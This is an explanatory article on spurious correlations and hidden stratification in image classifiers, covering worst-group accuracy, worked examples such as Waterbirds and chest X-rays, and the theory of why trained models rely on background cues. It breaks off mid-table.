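# Spurious correlations and hidden stratification in classifiers: how background cues and confounders cause failures on particular groups

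## What spurious correlations and hidden stratification are

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "water bird" or "land bird" to a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. To build a modern classifier, developers collect examples whose labels they already know, and a training procedure adjusts a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match those labels. A *spurious correlation* is an association in those examples between the label and something that merely accompanies it, such as the scenery behind a bird. *Hidden stratification* occurs when one label covers distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and the model performs better on some than on others. Either can give a model a high error rate on one kind of case despite an excellent overall score.

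In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image model to tell water birds from land birds. In their training images (the Waterbirds dataset), water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a water bird on land. The model was right on 97.3% of new images with the same make-up, but on only 60.0% of images with the combination of bird and background where it did worst. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

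The natural explanation is that the model relied on the background. Another possible explanation is that water birds on land are rare in that dataset, since a model may do badly on any kind of image with only 56 examples. Much of the research on this subject tries to tell such explanations apart, which requires separate terms for them.

### Features, shortcuts and confounders

A *feature* is any property of the input, such as a patch of colour, the shape of a bill or a mark in the corner of an X-ray. A *core feature* bears on the label in every setting of interest. A bird's shape is a core feature because a duck has the same bill and feet wherever it is photographed. A *spurious feature*, such as the background, is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature and works on the training distribution, which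 is data with the same make-up as the training examples. For example, a classifier takes a shortcut if it labels a bird a water bird because there is water behind it.

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation in its data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) points out that relevant correlations usually exist alongside the spurious ones, so a model could in theory solve the task from the core features alone. Showing that a given model uses a spurious correlation therefore requires testing the model, not just finding the correlation in the dataset.

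Researchers often call reliance on a shortcut "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, uses him as its model case. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not.

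Other names include "shortcut learning", "simplicity bias" and "group robustness". These lines of work overlap so heavily that *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods from several of them.

Nothing in the usual training procedure forbids a shortcut. *Ordinary training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the right label, and over n examples the quantity to minimise is

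(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

Every example has the same weight in the average, so errors on the 56 water birds on land, a little under 1.2% of the 4,795 examples, barely change it. The images also come with no explanation of what makes a bird a water bird. Sagawa and colleagues' model classified all its training images correctly, including those 56, but still failed on new images of water birds on land. Checking the training error for each group would therefore not have revealed the problem.

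A *confounder* is a factor that influences both the input and the label and so makes them correlate. For example, one hospital may treat sicker patients than its neighbour and use a different X-ray machine. Its images then show pneumonia more often and also carry traces of its machine, so those traces correlate with pneumonia even though the machine doesn't cause it. The hospital is the confounder, the machine's trace in the image is the spurious feature, and predicting pneumonia from that trace is the shortcut. Machine learning papers often use "confounder" for the spurious feature itself, but Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for its causal meaning.

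They also sort spurious correlations by origin. Some are *world-induced*, such as the correlation between water birds and watery habitats, where the birds do spend more of their time. Others are *sampling-induced*, meaning they come from how someone collected the data, as when only the water-bird pictures in a dataset happen to carry a photographer's signature. A larger and more careful collection would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with habitat.

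### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

A *group* is all the cases that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. A *minority group* is one that is rare in training and in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, such as water birds on land. In the preprint of the Clever Hans survey, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) write a group as g = (y, a), where y is the label and a is the value of the spurious feature, which they call the "spurious attribute".

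Suppose a test set contains m groups. Let p₁ be the share of test cases in the first group and A₁ the model's accuracy there, and so on for the rest. Then

average accuracy = p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … + pₘAₘ

worst-group accuracy = the smallest of A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ

Average accuracy depends on each group's share of the data, but worst-group accuracy does not. In an invented example with 10,000 images, 4,750 show water birds on water, 4,750 show land birds on land, 250 show water birds on land, and 250 show land birds on water. One model, the "background model", uses only the background. Another, the "mixed model", also makes some use of the bird, and is right on 98% of the images in each majority group and 60% in each minority group.

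| | Share of images | Background model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on water | 47.5% | 100% | 98% |
| Land birds on land | 47.5% | 100% | 98% |
| Water birds on land | 2.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Land birds on water | 2.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Average accuracy, these shares | | 95% | 96.1% |
| Average accuracy, equal groups | | 50% | 79% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 60% |

The mixed model's average accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1%, which is 1.1 percentage points above the background model's 95%. A gap that small would hardly affect anyone's choice between them. But the background model gets every minority image wrong, so on a test set with equal groups the gap grows to 29 points.

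Jiang and colleagues list two other measures used in the literature. *Average-group accuracy* is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, shown in the equal-groups row of the table. *Bias-conflicting accuracy* is the mean over only the groups where the spurious feature goes against the majority pattern. Here it is 0% and 60%, the same as the worst-group figures, because the two minority groups have equally low accuracy.

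Worst-group accuracy can be imprecise because it is measured on few cases. If a model's true accuracy in a group is 60%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 3 percentage points with 250 test images from that group, and about 10 with 25 images. Taking the minimum over many small groups also tends to select a group that scored low by chance, so the reported figure is likely to be too low.

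### The same weakness under another mixture

A *distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. In the bird example, failure under distribution shift and failure on a subgroup are the same defect, although the first sounds like a problem that arises after release and the second like one that was there from the start.

Let s be the fraction of test images that come from the two minority groups together. The background model's accuracy in percent is 100 − 100s, and the mixed model's is 98 − 38s. At s = 0.05, as in the original test, the accuracies are 95% and 96.1%. They fall to 50% and 79% at s = 0.5, and to 0% and 60% at s = 1. Below about s = 0.032, the background model is more accurate. These differences come entirely from the mixture of images, since the models stay the same. The same failure can appear as poor accuracy on a subgroup,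 when a researcher breaks down the original test results by group, or as a sharp drop in accuracy under distribution shift, when a user takes the background model to a flooded field where most of the photographs show land birds in front of water.

Sagawa and colleagues show that the highest expected loss over all possible mixtures of the known groups equals the expected loss on the worst single group. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the group with the highest loss has all the weight. Similarly, accuracy on any mixture is at least as high as accuracy on the worst group, so the mixed model's accuracy cannot fall below 60% on any mixture of the four groups.

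The floor applies only to mixtures of those four groups, and only if the images within each group stay of the same kind. It doesn't cover images from a night-time infrared camera or pictures of a bird on a snowfield. Jiang and colleagues treat *group robustness* and *domain generalisation* as related but separate fields of research. Group robustness concerns consistent performance across groups defined in advance, while domain generalisation concerns performance on kinds of data that were not in training. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, a model that ignored backgrounds completely could still fail on infrared images, because birds look different in them.

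Medical researchers usually look for shift with an *external test*, which uses data from a site that supplied no training data. A drop in performance is hard to interpret without more information. *Chest radiographs and machine learning*, a review of the use of these models on chest X-rays, attributes uneven performance to differences in imaging equipment, patient populations and the distribution of diseases, as well as to overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data). A new hospital can easily differ in several of these ways at once, with familiar groups in new proportions and images unlike any in the training set. A good result can also mislead, because the shortcut still works if the new hospital shares the spurious correlation.

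### Hidden stratification and its other causes

These calculations require knowing the background of each image, but often the only recorded label is the broad class.

A *subclass* is a kind of case within one label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "lung cancer", a label that covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edges. If the test data carry only the broad label, nobody can calculate the accuracy for each kind of tumour, and the overall figure mostly reflects the most common kinds. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that serious diseases are, as a rough rule, less common than mild ones. The cases that matter most to patients may therefore have the least influence on the overall figure.

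Many medical studies report the *AUC* in place of accuracy. Their models output a score for each case, and the AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It offers no protection here. When the positive cases fall into subclasses with shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and the model ranks them all against the same negative cases, the overall AUC is again a weighted average:

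AUC = w₁AUC₁ + w₂AUC₂ + …

Suppose 80% of the positive cases are easy, with an AUC of 0.95, and the remaining 20% are hard, with an AUC of 0.70. The overall AUC is 0.90, and if a paper publishes only that figure, readers can't tell that the AUC on the hard cases is 0.70.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name four characteristics of a subclass that can lower a model's performance on it. The first is rarity, which leaves the model few examples to learn from and gives errors on them little weight in the average loss. The second is poor labelling, which pushes the model towards wrong answers in training and distorts the measurement of its performance in testing. Oakden-Rayner's team suspects that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which would make labels from clinical practice least reliable for those findings. The third is subtle signs, such as a fracture that barely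 shows. The fourth is a spurious correlate. In a public collection of chest X-rays, most patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and a model did much worse on those without one. The drain is a consequence of the diagnosis rather than a confounder, so a feature can be spurious without a confounder behind it.

Spurious correlation and hidden stratification can occur together or separately. Water birds on land are a subclass of water birds. If nobody has recorded the backgrounds, a model's failure on this subclass is hidden stratification, and a spurious correlation may well be the cause. Once somebody records the backgrounds, the stratification is no longer hidden, but the correlation remains. Hidden stratification can also occur without a spurious correlation, as when a model misses a rare type of fracture in images that contain no misleading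 cue.

The causes also occur together in the same cases, which makes the 60.0% in the bird study ambiguous. Putting the same bird on a new background would help distinguish them. The model's answer should change if it relies on the background, and should mostly stay the same if the only problem is that such images are rare.

Statistical adjustment can help to separate possible causes of failure when nobody can alter the input. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of screening mammograms, found that architectural distortion (a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue) raised the risk that a model would miss an abnormality, even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. This is more consistent with the distortion being a subtle sign than with confounding by age or race, but adjustment can only account for factors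 that researchers have recorded. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* recommends that developers evaluate each relevant subset separately, so the test data must include the information needed to identify the subsets.

### Spurious for which purpose

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, either because it arose by chance or because some other variable drives both quantities. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term more loosely. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed an initial sample of 65 papers and found very few that relied on causal theory or a formal causal definition. In one of their examples, tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, so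 the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is also stable, so a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well.

Bell and Wang argue that researchers in practice judge whether a correlation serves their purpose. They find four standards in use: whether the feature is relevant to the task, whether the correlation holds in unseen data, whether a human would use the feature, and whether using it causes social or ethical harm. A feature can meet some of these standards and fail others. Habitat is an unreliable cue in unseen data if birds appear in unusual places, but birdwatchers routinely rely on it, so it is acceptable by the human standard. The potential harm depends on the task, since missing a collapsed lung might kill someone, while mislabelling a duck hurts nobody.

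Steinmann and colleagues note that if the aim were to classify the same bird photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the correlation with the bird's shape would be spurious. The photographs could be identical for both tasks.

Definitions that leave out the purpose have problems. Jiang and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, this is false of the training data, where the attribute predicts the label very well, which is why models learn it. Steinmann and colleagues object in their survey that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. They are right, and a perfect correlation is the worst case. If every water bird in training is on water and every land bird is on land, the minority groups are empty, and a rule about the background fits the data exactly as well as a rule about the bird.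 The images and labels alone are then not enough to determine which rule the developer intended.

Developers have to decide which correlations are spurious based on where the model will have to work. If a classifier will only sort photographs from one marsh, where the water birds never leave the water and the land birds never enter it, the background indicates the type of bird as reliably as the bird itself does.

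## Theory: when using the background is the best rule on average

In most places the background usually, but not always, matches the bird, so a rule that uses the background makes some errors. That rule can still have a lower average error than any other, so training can work as intended and produce a model that relies on the background.

### A worked example

Suppose half of a large set of photographs show water birds and half show land birds. The bird's shape indicates the right class in 90% of them, because some birds are distant, blurred or half hidden. The background indicates the right class in 95%. The two cues are independent given the class, so a water bird on land is no more likely to have a misleading shape than a water bird on water.

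| Shape indicates | Background indicates | Photographs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right class | Right class | 855 |
| Wrong class | Right class | 95 |
| Right class | Wrong class | 45 |
| Wrong class | Wrong class | 5 |

The choice between the cues matters only in the 140 photographs where they disagree. The background is right in 95 of these and the shape in 45. A rule that follows the background therefore scores 95% overall, compared with 90% for shape alone, and no other rule based on these two cues does better.

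Log-odds give the same answer in a form that extends to other cases. If a cue is right with probability p, its log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. That comes to 2.20 for the shape and 2.94 for the background. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) includes a proof that, for two cues that are independent given the class,

log-odds from both = log-odds from shape + log-odds from background − log-odds of the class beforehand

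The last term is zero here because the classes are equally common. A cue counts as positive if it indicates a water bird and negative if it indicates a land bird. When the shape indicates a land bird and the background a water bird, the sum is about 0.7, which corresponds to a 68% probability of a water bird. The best rule therefore follows the background whenever the two cues disagree.

The minority groups are the 50 of the 1,000 photographs in which the background is misleading. The best rule gets all 50 wrong, although the shape indicates the correct class in 45 of them. Like the earlier background model, it has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, and its overall accuracy falls to 50% where the background is uninformative. The shape rule scores 90% on both measures.

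Spurious cues that are each weaker than the core feature can have this effect together. Suppose the vegetation and the colour of the light each indicate the right class 80% of the time, independently of each other and of the shape given the class. Each has log-odds of 1.39, so together they outweigh the shape's 2.20. The best rule is now 92.8% accurate, but it's wrong whenever both cues indicate the wrong class.

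### What the incentive depends on

Now suppose the photographs are sharper and the shape is right 99% of the time. The shape's log-odds rise to 4.60, above the background's 2.94, so the best rule follows the shape and scores 99%, both overall and in the minority groups.

The background still affects the model's confidence. The class that the shape indicates has a probability of 99.95% when the background agrees, but only 84% when it doesn't. Most classifiers are trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. (For a model that uses only the spurious feature, *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives that the output with the lowest expected cross-entropy is that feature's log-odds.) In the example, the expected loss is 0.056 with shape alone and 0.030 with both cues, so using the background still lowers the loss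 even though it no longer changes any label. This is harmless if the user takes the more probable class, but a user who acts only when the probability of a water bird is at least 90% would miss every water bird on land.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues found both patterns in a general version of this problem, with two binary cues and a squared-error loss. When the core cue was right 75% of the time and the spurious cue 80% or 90%, depending on the training set, the predictor with the lowest average loss followed the spurious cue, and it was wrong 90% of the time when that cue's correlation with the label was reversed. When the core cue was right 90% of the time and the spurious cue 75% or 80%, the predictor's decisions followed the core cue, but its output, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.94 when the cues agreed and only 0.45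 when they didn't.

The incentive to use the spurious feature therefore depends on both how noisy the core feature is and how strong the spurious correlation is. In an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), the core feature predicts a continuous target with an error of variance σ², and the spurious feature is a copy of the target with noise of variance 1. The best linear predictor gives the spurious feature a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1) and the core feature a weight of 1/(σ² + 1). The spurious feature gets 91% of the weight when σ² = 10 and 9% when σ² = 0.1. Its weight is zero only if the core feature has no noise. *Freeze then Train* (2022) derives a related condition for two-layer networks. Roughly, ordinary training is guaranteed to learn features that remain useful after the spurious correlation breaks only if the core feature is less noisy than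 the spurious one.

With more data of the same kind, the best rule would still use the background. Ten million photographs from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the 90% and the 95%, and Kamath and colleagues' calculation in effect assumes unlimited data already. A different kind of data would help, such as sharper pictures, or pictures in which each bird appears equally often on land and water. The same reasoning applies to the trace a scanner leaves in an X-ray if disease rates differ between hospitals.

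### Splitting the error of the worst group

Shape and background in real images are more complex than two yes-or-no cues. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the worst group's error in terms of these embeddings.

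In the theoretical model, the embeddings of each group form a Gaussian cloud. The clouds have different centres but the same spread, described by the covariance matrix Σ. Changing the class from land birds to water birds on the same background shifts the centre by a fixed amount, Δcore. Changing the background from land to water for the same class shifts it by another fixed amount, Δspur. The two classes are equally common, and the minority groups are almost absent from the training data.

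Let β be the list of weights in the last layer. The standard deviation of the weighted sum within a group is then √(βᵀΣβ). Two quantities, measured in these standard deviations, determine the error:

K = βᵀΔcore / √(βᵀΣβ)

S = βᵀΔspur / √(βᵀΣβ)

K is how far the model's score moves when the bird changes, and S is how far it moves when the background changes. The decision threshold lies midway between the two majority groups. If S is positive, the minority groups have the highest error, and

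worst-group error = Φ(S/2 − K/2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The error in the majority groups is Φ(−S/2 − K/2). (If S is negative, which Park and colleagues consider rare, the majority groups do worse.)

The sign of S is the only difference between the two formulas. A strong response to the background helps the majority groups by exactly as much as it hurts the minority ones, in standard deviations. Some invented values show the effect:

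| K | S | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.3% | 84.1% |

All three models have the same average error on data with almost no minority cases, so that error gives no reason to choose the first model over the third.

Park and colleagues also show that, under these assumptions, ordinary training would choose weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(Δcore + Δspur). The two shifts are simply added, so the formula treats bird and background alike. If the features are uncorrelated, each one's weight is its shift divided by its noise variance, which matches the optimal classifier in another Gaussian model, from *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021). If bird and background also occupy separate features, the minority error exceeds 50% exactly when the background's shift is larger, relative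 to its noise, than the bird's. This is the continuous counterpart of comparing 2.94 with 2.20.

The formula for the weights assumes that the minority groups are nearly absent. With a substantial minority group, the embeddings of each class would no longer form a single Gaussian cloud, and the formula would not hold. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that a real network's weights may differ from the ideal ones. They defend the assumption that classes share a covariance by citing evidence that the spreads of different classes become more alike during training. The formula also takes the embeddings as given, so it does not explain why a network would represent the background clearly and the bird poorly.

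### Regularisation and a redundant background

In the worked example, the background carries information that the shape lacks. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study a case where the background carries no information beyond what the shape carries, and they still find an incentive to use it.

Their model predicts a number instead of a class. Each input has a core part x and a background part b, each a list of d numbers. The label is g = xᵀθ* + ε, where θ* is the list of true weights and ε is random noise. The background doesn't appear in this equation. It is correlated with the label only through its correlation with x, so anyone who knew x and θ* could ignore it. From n training examples, the model learns the weights θ that minimise

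average of (prediction − g)² + λ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The constant λ sets the strength of *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that developers often use to limit overfitting.

To measure dependence on the background, Bombari and Mondelli define

C = Cov(f(x̃, b), g)

C is the covariance between the original label g and the model's output f when x̃, the core part of an unrelated example, replaces the core part x. With images, this is like pasting a random bird over the original one and checking whether the model's output still correlates with the original bird's label. If the model ignores the background, C is zero.

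Without regularisation, and with enough examples to determine the weights, C is zero on average over the label noise, but with regularisation its average is generally not zero. For example, suppose there is one core feature and one background feature, each with variance 1, a correlation of 0.9 between them, and unlimited data. The true weights are 1 and 0, but with λ = 0.1 the learned weights are about 0.73 and 0.23. Sharing the weight between the two features lowers the sum of squared weights from 1 to about 0.58, and the predictions become only slightly less accurate because the features usually move together.

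Bombari and Mondelli then prove a trade-off between C and the *test loss*, the expected squared error on new data with the same make-up as the training data. They assume Gaussian inputs, core features that are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance, and sufficiently many examples relative to the number of features. Under these conditions, the λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where C is positive and rising. A developer who tunes λ in the usual way, by minimising error on held-out data, will therefore choose a model that depends on the background. (A very large λ drives C back towards zero, but only because it shrinks all the model's outputs, and the test loss rises.)

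That dependence increases error on data where core and background are unrelated. If outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error on such data is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). For C = 0.6, this lower bound is 0.4, while always predicting the mean would give an error of 1.

Regularisation lowers the test loss here because weights learned from a limited sample are unreliable. In Bombari and Mondelli's formula for the test loss, this benefit shrinks as n grows relative to d, so the best λ approaches zero, and so does C. More data of the same kind would eventually remove the incentive to use the spurious feature, but it can't do so in the bird example, where the background remains informative even when the shape is known.

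Setting λ to zero may not stop a large model from depending on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a network with a fixed random first layer, and many more parameters than training examples, makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model with a positive λ, even when the network is trained without regularisation. They also trained ordinary two-layer networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and these depended clearly on the spurious feature with almost no regularisation. The proof doesn't cover these networks, because their first layers are trained, but the results are consistent with it.

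### From an incentive to a network

These results all concern the rule that would minimise some average. Experiments can test whether a particular network learns that rule, and the simplest ones use artificial data in which the researchers know the strength of each cue.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports such a test on inputs made up of only two binary cues. The stable cue was right 75% of the time. The unstable cue was right 95% of the time in one training set and 70% in the other, but 10% in the test set. A three-layer network with ordinary training was right 9.9% of the time on the test set, almost exactly as often as if it had followed the unstable cue.

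Arjovsky and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green and trained a small network to classify each digit as below five or not, after flipping a quarter of the labels at random. The digit therefore agreed with the label 75% of the time, and the colour 80% or 90%. The network scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on data where the colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Following colour alone would have given 10%, so the network relied mostly on colour but not entirely. A network that was given the images in greyscale scored 73.0%.

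Park and colleagues' experiments on similar data suggest that a network's reliance on colour also depends on how much more predictive colour is than the digit. When colour is right 80% of the time, its log-odds are 1.39 against the digit's 1.10, so the best rule on average follows colour and gets every minority case wrong. Their network still got 30.9% right in its worst group, compared with 7.8% when colour was right 90% of the time.

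The researchers deliberately made the core feature noisy in these experiments. In real photographs, nobody knows how reliable a cue the bird's shape is once a network has extracted it. A person can probably tell a duck from a sparrow in well over 95% of clear pictures, and at that accuracy the best rule would use the bird. Yet Sagawa and colleagues' model was right on only 60.0% of images in its worst group. Either shape is a much noisier cue for a network than for a person, or networks can come to rely on the background even when the bird would be enough.

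## Theory: why networks use the cue even when the object is enough

Suppose the bird's shape indicates the right class in every photograph. A rule that uses only the shape then makes no errors, so the incentive to use the background in the worked example disappears. But many other rules also classify every training image correctly, including some that rely on the background and treat the minority images as exceptions. The rule a network learns depends on how large the weights must be for each rule, how many examples the network would have to memorise, and which feature it learns first.

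### The maximum-margin classifier

Linear classifiers are the easiest to analyse. Let x be a list of core features that describe the bird's shape, and let s be the background, with the value +B for water and −B for land. The classifier computes

score = w·x + vs + b

and labels the image a water bird if the score is positive. Here w is the list of weights on the core features, v is the weight on the background, and b is a constant. With y = +1 for water birds and −1 for land birds, the *margin* of an example is y times its score, which is positive when the classifier is right. The *norm* of the weights, written ‖·‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares.

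The *maximum-margin classifier* has the smallest norm of any linear classifier that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. An example's distance from the decision boundary is its margin divided by the norm, so this classifier keeps the nearest training examples as far from the boundary as possible. *Gradient descent*, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If some linear rule separates the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss (the cross-entropy loss for two classes) brings a linear classifier closer and closer to the maximum-margin one.

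Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked when this classifier relies on the background. They restricted themselves to tasks that meet five conditions:

- The core features determine the label perfectly.
- The distribution of the core features is the same in training and in later use.
- Given the label, the background is independent of the core features, so water birds on land look like water birds on water.
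- The background takes only two values in training.
- The input lists the core features and the background separately, so a linear rule can weight them separately.

Each condition rules out a simpler explanation of failure. Without the fourth condition, for example, the background could consist of many independent cues, each right slightly more than half the time. Their sum could separate the training data without the shape, and the maximum-margin classifier would use that sum.

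In the simplest task of this kind, the shape is a single number equal to y, and the background is either B or −B. A linear classifier gives them weights w and v. A margin of at least 1 on all four combinations of bird and background requires w + vB ≥ 1 and w − vB ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are w = 1 and v = 0. The maximum-margin classifier therefore gives the background no weight, however rare the minority groups are. Some further factor must explain why a model fails on such data.

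### Geometric skew

In real data, some images show their class more clearly than others. Nagarajan and colleagues passed images of handwritten digits through a fixed layer of random weights and fitted maximum-margin classifiers to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The classifiers' norm grew with the number of training images, as it did on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They haven't proved why this happens, but they suspect that a larger sample contains more of the rare, difficult images.

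A minority group is a small sample, so it should contain few difficult images. Let ‖w_min‖ be the smallest norm of a classifier that uses only the core features and gives every minority example a margin of at least 1, and let ‖w_all‖ be the same quantity for the whole training set. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms a *geometric skew*. When the gap is large, the classifier can reach this margin on the whole training set with a smaller norm than ‖w_all‖ by using the background for the majority and the core features mainly for the minority.

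An invented example shows the saving. Suppose the shape is a single number. The least clear water bird on water has a shape value of 1, while the least clear of the few water birds on land has a value of 4. The land birds mirror these values with the opposite sign, and B = 2. A classifier that uses only the shape needs a weight of 1, so its norm is 1. A classifier with a weight of 0.4 on the shape and 0.3 on the background also reaches the required margins:

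hardest majority image: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1

hardest minority image: 0.4 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1

Its norm is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, the smallest possible, so this is the maximum-margin classifier. It makes no errors on the training data. But a new water bird on land with a shape value of 1 scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it a land bird.

Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem bounds the weight on the background for any task that meets the five conditions. For B = 1 and r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, its informal version is

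1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

The full version adds small corrections, which matter if the background signal is faint. Replacing a helpful background with a misleading one lowers an example's margin by 2v, so an example whose margin was exactly 1 is misclassified if v is above 0.5. The lower bound guarantees that v is above 0.5 when r is below 1/16. If the minority group is almost as hard to separate as the whole dataset, say r = 0.9, the upper bound keeps v below about 0.11. For values of r in between, the bounds can be too loose to determine whether v is above 0.5. At r = 0.5, for example, they allow any v from 0 to 1.

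The theorem implies that reliance on the background should grow as the minority group shrinks. Nagarajan and colleagues found this pattern when they added a two-valued "background colour" to the digit data. Accuracy on test images where the colour was always misleading fell steadily as they strengthened the correlation in the training data. However, they gave the random layer enough outputs for a linear rule to separate the training images, which is a weaker condition than having a linear rule that is right on every possible digit. Some of the growth in the norm may therefore come from fitting individual hard-to-classify images.

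The proof covers only linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues use its reasoning to explain failures in a ResNet, a common deep image network. They added a line to CIFAR10 photographs, with a colour that correlated with the class only in training, and accuracy fell by roughly 10% or more on the shifted test data. In another experiment, they tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. Accuracy still fell by about 20% or more when all the test photographs were green. They trace this to a correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels. The correlation was invisible in the pictures, so recording visible attributes such as the tint would not have revealed it.

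### Statistical skew

Duplicating an image doesn't change the maximum-margin classifier, because the copy imposes the same requirement as the original. But real training stops before it reaches that classifier, and until then the number of copies does matter.

In the example with four kinds of image, let B = 1 and let the background be right with probability p. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so they influence the weights equally. The average push on the background weight is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, compared with 1 for the shape weight. If p = 0.95, the background weight grows 90% as fast as the shape weight at first. In the limit, the background weight is negligible relative to the shape weight, but training approaches that limit slowly because the steps become very small once most of the loss is gone.

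Nagarajan and colleagues analyse this with the exponential loss, e to the power of minus the margin, which behaves much like the logistic loss. In the four-image task the background weight approaches

v = ½ log(p/(1 − p))

which is half the log-odds of the background. The shape weight keeps growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the training time t. Solving the equations for p = 0.95, with both weights starting at zero, gives a background weight that is 24% of the shape weight at t = 1,000, 11% at t = 1,000,000 and about 5% at t = 10¹². Halving the reliance on the background thus means squaring the training time.

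The general theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues covers any task that meets the five conditions and has no geometric skew. The background's contribution to the score, relative to that of the core features, shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. It shrinks more slowly in absolute terms when the spurious correlation is stronger, and when p = 0.5 both bounds on it are zero. They call this effect of unequal group sizes *statistical skew*. It is fairly mild in the four-image task, because the shape weight is always larger than the background weight and the classifier gets all four kinds of image right. The classifier makes errors only if new images have stronger backgrounds or less distinct shapes than the training images.

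To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a control dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with a spurious feature that matched the label and once with one that didn't. They then made a second dataset by duplicating the matching images until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Both datasets contain the same distinct images, so neither has geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced dataset were nevertheless more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature, on both digits and CIFAR10. The CIFAR10 version used only 5,000 distinct photographs, which kept overall accuracy low, but the comparison is still informative.

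Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that without either skew, linear classifiers on these tasks don't rely on the background. They don't claim this for deep networks on real images, where any of the five conditions may fail.

### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can fit a training image without learning anything that carries over to other images. If it can do this for every exception to a shortcut, relying on the shortcut causes no training errors. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied whether this makes larger models worse on minority groups. A model is *overparameterised* if it has more than enough parameters to classify every training example correctly.

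They used two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits. The task was to tell blond from non-blond hair, the spurious feature was gender, and blond men were the smallest group. When training most of the models, they *upweighted* the minority groups, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the training data so that all groups counted equally in the total.

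For CelebA they trained a ResNet and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they took features from a fixed, previously trained network, applied between 1 and 10,000 random projections, and fitted a linear classifier to the results. Average error fell as the models grew, but error in the worst group rose:

| Upweighted models | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error in testing |
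|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest model | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, largest models | 0% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 projections | 17.7% | 26.6% |
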